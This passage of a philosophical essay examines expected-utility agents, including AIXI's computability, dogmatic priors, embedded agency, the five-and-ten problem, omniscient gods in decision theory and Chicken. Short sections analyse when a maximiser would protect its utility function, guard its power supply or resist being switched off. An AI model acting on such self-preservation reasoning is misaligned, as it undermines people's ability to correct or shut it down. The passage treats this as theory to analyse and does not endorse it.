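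Theorists also often infer that a maximiser would protect its utility function, since a later version with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an exception. Suppose other agents can partly observe an AI system's utility function and will make a profitable agreement only with a system that values keeping its word. The system may then best serve its original goals by changing its utility function to value keeping its word. Whether a maximiser protects its goals therefore depends partly on what other agents can observe and how they respond.

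### AIXI and the limits of computation

Complicated goals are only part of the difficulty. A maximiser also has to work out what its acts will lead to, and the best-known ideal for this is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts without any specific knowledge of its environment and treats every computer program of a certain kind as a hypothesis about it. Each program takes AIXI's acts as input and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. A program that is $\ell$ binary digits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards programs that have made a wrong prediction and chooses the act $a$ with the highest value of

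$$\sum_{q} w_q\,V_q(a)$$

Here $q$ ranges over the programs that fit everything that has happened so far, and $w_q$ is the weight of $q$, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. $V_q(a)$ is the total reward that AIXI would get from $q$ if it did $a$ and then kept following the same rule.

Suppose only two programs remain after six dry days. One is 3 digits long and makes every day dry, while the other is 5 digits long and brings rain every seventh day. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI has a credence of 0.8 that tomorrow will be dry. With the usual picnic values and a one-day horizon, going outdoors is worth 8 and staying in is worth 6. If it rains, AIXI drops the first program.

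No computer can carry out this rule over all programs, because some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. A computer could instead run each program for longer and longer and keep revising its estimates. The problem is "limit computable" if the revisions eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. The paper proves that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an unlimited future, is not limit computable.

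The ideal agent cannot be computed, even in the limit, for two reasons. If two acts have exactly the same value, the computer's estimates of them may keep switching order, and it can never establish that they are tied. The original definition of value also counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations, and no finite amount of checking can show that a program will run forever. Leike and Hutter solve the first problem by accepting any act whose value is within a small margin of the best, and the second by defining value one step at a time. The resulting agent is nearly optimal and limit computable. However, a machine that stops calculating after an hour may still be far from the right answer, and the theorem does not bound the error.

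In *Standard agent properties*, Yudkowsky (2015) distinguishes ideal updating from what bounded agents do. A bounded agent cannot evaluate every possible act, so except in very simple cases it cannot find the literal maximum of expected utility.

### A prior that frightens AIXI out of exploring

An agent with unlimited computing power might still behave badly if it started with the wrong beliefs. AIXI's starting beliefs depend on the programming language, because it gives more weight to shorter programs, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. In prediction, changing the language can add only a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that there is no similar guarantee for action.

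Leike and Hutter's main example is a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any policy that a computer could follow, such as always having the picnic indoors. The prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows the policy. If AIXI ever does anything else, that world gives it a reward of 0 forever, a punishment they call "hell".

We can apply their construction to the picnic by dividing the usual values by 10, so that rewards lie between 0 and 1. An indoor picnic then gives 0.6 a day, and a dry outdoor picnic gives 1. Suppose the dogmatic prior gives the world with hell a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture of worlds a weight of 0.05, which become about 0.91 and 0.09 when rescaled to sum to 1. Going outdoors even once then has an expected value of at most 0.09, averaged over the future, while staying in is worth 0.6, so AIXI stays in.

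AIXI also gets no evidence against hell while it stays indoors, because the world with hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations there. Its credence in hell therefore stays at 0.91. AIXI would go out only if it came to expect less than about 0.1 from staying in, since it would then have little to lose. Although it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, it may never learn what would happen if it acted differently.

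Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of programming language affects attempts to rank agents by intelligence. One proposed measure averages an agent's rewards over all environments, using a prior that weights each environment according to the chosen language. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same language as the measure, but it can score almost as low as possible if it uses a different one. Some languages also give a policy of doing nothing almost the highest possible score. The choice of prior can make almost any policy look intelligent, much as Dewey made every policy optimal by choosing the utilities.

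Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the language to be easy to translate into a standard one leaves open which standard to choose. Making AIXI explore more would help, but one version that does so has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Ordinary Bayesian agents do learn to act well in environments where no mistake is permanent, provided they look far enough ahead. The first condition rarely holds for people or robots, who can, for example, fall off cliffs.

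### What do approximations inherit?

Approximations to AIXI depend on the choice of prior, as AIXI itself does. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic example applies to Bayesian agents in general if we can choose their priors freely, and a person can have a dogmatic prior too. Someone who is almost certain that leaving her religious community would bring eternal punishment may never leave, and so may never encounter evidence against the belief. Her belief and her choice are both consistent with expected utility theory, so calling her irrational requires a further premise about which prior beliefs are reasonable.

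Limits on computing can also introduce new failures. AIXItl is a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action. In other cases, the limits may help. *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that an approximation of AIXI might escape a self-destructive pattern of behaviour because its reasoning is imperfect, and that what it does depends on how it approximates. So a machine whose method is almost the same as AIXI's may still behave quite differently, and we need to know how its shortcuts work to predict what it will do.

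### Do ideal norms bind limited thinkers?

Philosophers face a similar question about people, who can't follow every consequence of their beliefs. Julia Staffel argued in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that ideal norms still matter to such thinkers, because getting closer to the ideal in the right way brings them more of its benefits. Suppose the planner has a credence of 0.7 in dry weather and 0.5 in wet weather. She would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the day is dry and 50p for one worth £1 if it is wet. If she buys both, she pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather, so she loses 20p. If she lowers her credence in wet weather to 0.4, her credences still break the laws of probability, but she loses only 10p.

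An agent can come to resemble the ideal in the wrong way. An ideal Bayesian is certain of everything that logic can prove, so if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof, her credence in it is 1. A mathematician without a proof would be foolish to become certain of the conjecture just to resemble the ideal Bayesian, because the mathematician can't tell whether 1 is the ideal credence and might stake a house on something false. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related point about choice, which is that a system with limited resources might keep its preferences perfectly consistent only by giving up its original goals. For example, a delivery robot that came to value nothing would have consistent preferences but would no longer deliver parcels.

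Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the study of ideal thinkers against the objection that nobody can be required to do the impossible. Carr argues that what someone "ought" to believe depends partly on which of their limitations we hold fixed. If we ignore a mathematician's limitations, she ought to have the credence in a conjecture that logic supports. If we hold them fixed, she ought to remain unsure until she sees a proof. The two judgements don't conflict, just as a runner can be slow for an Olympian and fast for her age.

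This seems the right way to treat the ideal. Staffel explains why a limited thinker should care about it, and Carr explains why falling short of it need not be a fault. We therefore can't conclude from the theorems alone that a person is irrational in the sense that deserves criticism. She is irrational in that sense only if she had a better way of thinking available that was worth the effort. The planner who overpays for two tickets probably had one, since adding 0.7 and 0.5 takes only a moment.

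### Embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, think that the standard model fails for real agents in a way that more computing power would not fix. They compare Alexei, who is like AIXI, with Emmy, who is like people and robots. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold every possible version of the game in his mind. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, and some of her actions may alter the parts she thinks with.

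Emmy cannot store a complete description of even one possible world, because it would have to include a complete description of herself. The true world is therefore not among her hypotheses. Bayesian updating still ensures that her predictions will not be much worse than those of the best hypothesis she considers. But without the true world among her hypotheses, her credences can go back and forth forever, and her estimates of averages or hidden causes can be badly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant also describe trying to map the final route of a road while the builders look at the map and deliberately take another route, so that even the cleverest mapmaker cannot draw an accurate map.

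Connecting AIXI to its own hardware does not turn it into Emmy. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* says that if we connected AIXItl's output to its source code, the result would no longer be AIXItl. Someone replying there expects the combined system to perform very poorly, because it would start without a good model of how it can modify itself and would probably replace itself with something useless.

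Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, propose a definition of intelligence for agents inside their environments. Demski and Garrabrant object that it still relies on a designer who considers the world from outside and selects an agent to put in it, whereas Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, has no such designer.

### Why would anyone take the five dollars?

Emmy also has trouble reasoning about her own acts. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The usual formula requires the expected utility of each act. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $10, she gives taking the $5 a probability of 0, and calculating what would probably happen if she took it means dividing 0 by 0.

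A program that relies on proofs can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what it would receive for each act. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so yields more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

Call the following sentence P: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." The argument has four steps:

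1. Suppose the program finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5, as its code requires.
2. The first half of P is now true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever the "if" part is false, and the program does not take the $10.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

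No step contains an error. The program takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 is worthless to it, and the proof works because the program takes the $5. The program would not learn otherwise from experience, since it never takes the $10.

One remedy is to make the program act unpredictably now and then, so that it can learn what other acts lead to. This can still mislead it, because a rare experiment may not show what a habit would lead to. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. She might go unpunished for a single unpredictable theft, but the interviewer would recognise a settled habit of stealing in advance and not hire her.

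People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something that nobody yet knows how to formalise. Part of the explanation may simply be that people think about the money and seldom prove anything about themselves before choosing. The calculating program is safe for the same reason. It compares two expected utilities using a method somebody programmed, and contains no description of itself that could interfere. So the problem concerns machines that model themselves in detail, and doesn't show that every program inside the world will choose badly.

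### A verdict on the Goldbach program

The table shows verdicts on five conclusions someone might draw about the simple program that searches for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by trying every string of symbols.

| Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anything it prints is a valid proof | Holds on any computer that runs the code correctly |
| It prints a proof if there is one | Holds with unlimited time and memory |
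| It prints a proof on a real computer | Holds only if a very short proof exists |
| It will look for more computing power | False, since searching strings is all it does |
| It will resist attempts to switch it off | False, since it neither represents the switch nor can affect it |

The third verdict follows from arithmetic. A string of 100 binary digits holds roughly a dozen characters of text, and there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, such strings. A computer that checked $10^{15}$ strings a second would need 40 million years to check them all. Any proof of Goldbach's conjecture is presumably far longer than a dozen characters. We would have to judge a cleverer prover than this exhaustive search by its record on other problems.

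The defender was therefore right that what the program prints is a question of fact, and that a computer faithfully simulating it would print the same thing until its memory or power ran out. None of the three break points changes this, because the program's goal is exactly defined, it needs no beliefs about an uncertain world, and it never reasons about itself. The defender's claims hold whether or not the program is an agent.

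Suppose an engineer instead builds a system that plans over the whole world and assigns utility 1 to futures in which her office printer produces a proof, and 0 to all others. If the system models its own hardware, can act outside the computer, and expects to find a proof given more time, it has a reason to protect its power supply. The last two rows of the table lack these premises.

The agents the defender said he could write down were different again, because their utility depended on what an ideal Turing machine would print. Unplugging a physical computer doesn't change what that abstract machine would print, so an agent that really had this utility function, and understood it, would have no reason to stop anyone from unplugging the computer.

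## Do the conclusions hold for gods?

The sceptic on LessWrong counted both humans and gods as real agents. We can ask what the expected-utility model implies about a god without deciding whether any exist. Rowe's *Can God Be Free?* describes the main Western conception of God as a being that necessarily exists and is necessarily all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a being has none of the limits on memory and computing time that separate people and machines from the ideal agent, so we might expect the model to fit it perfectly.

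### What omniscience does to the formula

Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, takes an omniscient being to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. *Omniprescience and serious deliberation* defines an "omniprescient" being as one that always believes all truths and nothing else, including truths about the future, with maximal confidence. Its credences are then all 0 or 1. If $s^*$ is the true state of the world, the expected-utility formula shrinks to

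$$EU(A) = U(A, s^*)$$

If tomorrow will be dry, the outdoor picnic is worth 10 to a god with the planner's tastes, and the indoor one is worth 6. If tomorrow will be wet, the outdoor picnic is worth 0 and the indoor one is still worth 6. Because the god knows what the weather will be, maximising expected utility is just picking the best outcome.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities no longer matter for a god that knows the outcome. When an indoor picnic became worth 8, the planner went indoors because she was only 70% confident of dry weather. A god that knew the day would be dry would still go out.

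Savage's theorem does not apply to such a being, because its preferences violate his axiom that the states can be divided into events too small to reverse a preference. However finely a god divides the states, one event contains the true state, and an act that yields a disaster in that event is certain to end in one. If outcomes have the same utility in every state, the god's preferences still reveal its credences, because it doesn't care what an act yields in any state except the true one. But they reveal only the order of its utilities, since values of 10, 9 and 0 would lead to the same choices as 10, 6 and 0.

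Some philosophers deny that anyone can know in advance about events that nothing has yet settled. If they are right, a god could know everything there is to know and still have a credence of 0.7 in dry weather, and the ordinary formula would apply again. Either way, a god with circular preferences would lose money, because Rabinowicz's money pump works even on someone who foresees every offer and every answer.

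### What if every world could be better?

There may be no best world for an all-powerful creator to choose. Suppose world 1 has a utility of 1, world 2 has a utility of 2, and so on without end. The creator's preferences are complete and transitive, and it knows what each act would bring about. But it can't maximise expected utility, because whichever world it picks, the next one is better. If an agent is by definition something that picks the act with the highest expected utility, this creator is not an agent, although nothing is wrong with its beliefs or preferences.

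The creator also can't settle for a world that is nearly the best. If the utilities were 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, there would be no best world, but the tenth world would be within a thousandth of the limit of 1. Leike and Hutter's remedy for AIXI, accepting any act within a small margin of the best, would work there. With utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, no margin is wide enough. *Can God Be Free?*, a review of Rowe's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the creator would have to choose knowing that some options were better by any amount one could name.

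Rowe argues that if every creatable world has a better alternative, then no perfect God has created a world, because a being who creates world 5 when it could have created the better world 6 could be surpassed by a being with higher standards, and nothing can surpass a perfect being. He also argues that if there is a best world, God is not free to create any other. That conclusion troubles people who want to thank God for a free choice, but it is compatible with the expected-utility model, which does not require that an agent could have chosen something worse.

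Langtry, in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, replies that someone choosing from an endless series should satisfice, or pick something good enough. He denies that you should always choose the option you have better reason to choose. This is persuasive in a human case. If the planner could have any whole number of pleasant afternoons by naming it, she would be foolish to stay silent just because there is always a larger number. But she would need to decide how many are enough, and she cannot work that out from the expected-utility formula.

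Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder suggested that a perfect being could pick a world at random. Two equally good creators might then end up with different worlds through luck. Maximising expected utility even seems to favour some lotteries over every single world. Suppose a lottery yields world 2 with probability 1/2, world 4 with probability 1/4, world 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. But a creator who foresees that the lottery will yield world 8 values the lottery at 8, and world 9 is better. Randomising can therefore improve the creator's expected utility only if the creator does not know the result in advance.

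Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, rejects Rowe's key premise by appealing to creatures with free will. If their choices help determine how good a world is, a creator may get a worse world than it could have had, even though its standards are no lower. This may defend the claim that the creator is good, but it doesn't supply a highest number in the series, so it doesn't help the definition of an agent as a maximiser.

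### Can a being that knows its choice still decide?

Kapitan defends an argument by Richard La Croix that an omniscient God cannot make decisions. Applied to the weather, it runs as follows:

1. If God decides on Monday to send rain on Wednesday, there was an earlier time when God did not know whether he would decide to do so.
2. God always knows everything that will happen.
3. Therefore, God never decides to send rain, or to do anything else.

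Philip Quinn attacked the first premise with the example of Smith, who knows that he will decide to go to a concert if White invites him. Smith then learns that White will invite him tomorrow, and infers that he will decide to go. Kapitan answered that Smith has already made up his mind and will only reaffirm his decision tomorrow.

Kapitan himself defends the premise by starting from what it is like to decide. Someone choosing between two acts takes both to be open, so she assumes that nothing she knows settles which she will do. An omniscient being knows which it will do, so neither act can seem open to it. Quinn also suggested that God might have made every decision at the first moment of time, so that there was no earlier moment when he was ignorant of them. Kapitan replies that God would have to regard the act as open no later than the moment of decision. At the moment he decided, God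 would then truly believe that he had not yet decided.

Isaac Levi made a broader claim about ordinary agents, that deliberation crowds out prediction. On his view, the planner cannot have any credence about which option she will choose while she is still choosing. One argument for this is that her bets would not reveal such a credence. If she has no strong preference about the picnic and is offered a bet that pays £1 if she goes outdoors, she might pay 90p for it and then go outdoors to win, so we can't infer from the 90p how likely she thought she was to go.

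The example shows that a bet is a bad way to measure such a credence, but she could still have the credence. Someone who has ordered tea on 95 of her last 100 visits to a café can expect, while reading the menu, to order it again. This reply to Levi does not refute Kapitan's argument, which depends only on the claim that she cannot be certain.

A god's certainty about its own acts also causes a mathematical problem in Jeffrey's theory. The value of every act the god will not perform is 0 divided by 0, as it was for Emmy when she was certain she would take the $10. In Savage's theory, acts have no probabilities, so the god can still compare what each would yield in the true state. Whether an omniscient being fits expected utility theory therefore depends partly on which version we use.

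A defender of the model can reply that maximising does not require deliberation. The calculating program prints the better of two acts without regarding either as open, and a god might do what is best without making up its mind. Quinn thought God could at least have intentions, fixed from eternity. Kapitan doubts even this, since there seems to be no point in intending what one knows will happen anyway. If Kapitan is right, a behaviourist could still describe a god's acts as maximising utility, but the theory could not be applied to a god by a mentalist who wants it to explain how beliefs and desires lead to intentional action.

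*Omniprescience and serious deliberation* considers a narrower argument, derived from Kapitan's, about choosing between acts when you know your reasons don't conclusively favour any of them. A god with a single best option would never need to make such a choice, but one facing an endless series of ever better worlds apparently would.

Another reply is to restrict what a god knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which God has the greatest consistent combination of knowledge, power and benevolence, so a perfect being could lack some knowledge if having it would reduce its power. Such a being might not know its own future choices. One could also reply that gods decide differently from us. Kapitan accepts that this is possible but asks how they would do it and why we should still call it deciding. That is a fair demand, similar to the one the sceptic made about calling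 programs agents.

### How a god can lose at Chicken

In *Superior Beings* (2007), the political scientist Brams uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would act differently from us. He finds that omniscience can be a handicap. His main example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the god's rank first.

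| | Human swerves | Human drives on |
|---|---|---|
| God swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| God drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The god foresees what the human will do and picks its best reply. If the human is going to swerve, the god drives on and gets 4. If the human is going to drive on, the god swerves, because 2 is better than 1. A human who knows that the god is omniscient can work out that swerving will bring her 2 and driving on will bring her 4, so she drives on and the god swerves.

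In Chicken, the god maximises its utility at every step and still gets its second-worst outcome. It can't escape by refusing to play, because refusing amounts to swerving, as *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, identifies Chicken as one of six games with this feature, out of 78 distinct games in which two players with two options each strictly rank the four outcomes.

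A predictor that is sometimes wrong can have the same problem. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) considers a player who predicts the other's choice correctly with probability $p$. If we apply its method to Chicken and treat the ranks as utilities, the human expects $4p + 1(1-p)$ from driving on and $2p + 3(1-p)$ from swerving. Driving on is better whenever $p$ is above one half. If a crash had a utility of −20 instead of 1, $p$ would have to be above 0.92. Brams and Kilgour also find eight games in which prediction helps both players, because a good enough predictor leads them to an otherwise unstable outcome that each ranks first or second.

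Brams resolves the paradox by letting the players change their choices in turn. If the god has swerved and the human has not, the god can turn back into the human's path, and the human then does better by swerving. This makes more sense in a standoff between countries than in a car. Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. Brams and Jordan could both be right if "normal" games are those in which each player chooses once, since adding countermoves produces a different game.

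The god could also do better with a different policy. If the human knew that the god would drive on no matter what it foresaw, she would swerve, and the god would get 4. But the god would have to be willing to crash if she drove on too, even though swerving would be the better act in that case. So an agent that always picks the best act may not have the policy that would benefit it most if others knew about it.

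### A standard for limited minds

In the 2012 exchange on LessWrong, the sceptic proposed that a kind of omniscience involving Chaitin's omega could provide an objective standard for decisions. Omega is the probability that a computer program written by tossing a coin for each binary digit would eventually stop. Anyone who knew the first thousand digits of omega could work out which programs of up to a thousand digits ever stop, but no program could print all its digits.

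These digits would settle many mathematical questions. For example, a short program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. The sceptic thought a decision policy that used every digit would be better justified than one that did not. We could then judge limited minds, with their ambiguous mixtures of belief and preference, by how closely they approximated that policy.

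A mind that knew omega would still be far from omniscient. The planner could not use omega to find out whether tomorrow will be dry. A machine given omega could solve only those mathematical problems that are limit computable, so it still could not follow AIXI's original rule.

Another commenter objected that a decision can be optimal only relative to a utility function. An agent that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips could use the digits of omega just as well as one that wanted pleasant picnics, but the two would act very differently. The objection is right about the proposal as it stands, because knowing which programs stop doesn't determine what an agent wants.

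The answer offered in the thread was that sufficiently wise agents might come to pursue the same goals by bargaining, even if they could never meet. Suppose two gods live in separate valleys. One wants as many lakes as possible across both valleys, and the other wants as many parks. The lake-lover's valley has room for 4 lakes or 10 parks, and the park-lover's valley has room for 4 parks or 10 lakes. If each god builds what it wants, there will be 4 lakes and 4 parks, but if each builds what the other wants, there will be 10 of each.

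Each god would still do better by building what it wants while the other cooperates. But if each knows how the other decides, each can choose to cooperate only if it predicts that the other will too. An observer would see the lake-lover building parks and might conclude that it likes parks. If many agents reasoned like this, they might all act on a mixture of everyone's values, which would look like a shared goal.

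The commenter who explained this idea found it plausible but not very likely. It fails when agents have nothing to gain from each other. If one god wanted as many lakes as possible and the other wanted as few as possible, no bargain could help both. In the game of Chicken, an agent that knows how another decides can exploit it instead of cooperating. The outcome of a successful bargain would still depend on who took part and what they wanted at the start. If a third god who wanted only paperclips joined the other two, the shared goal would have to include some paperclips.
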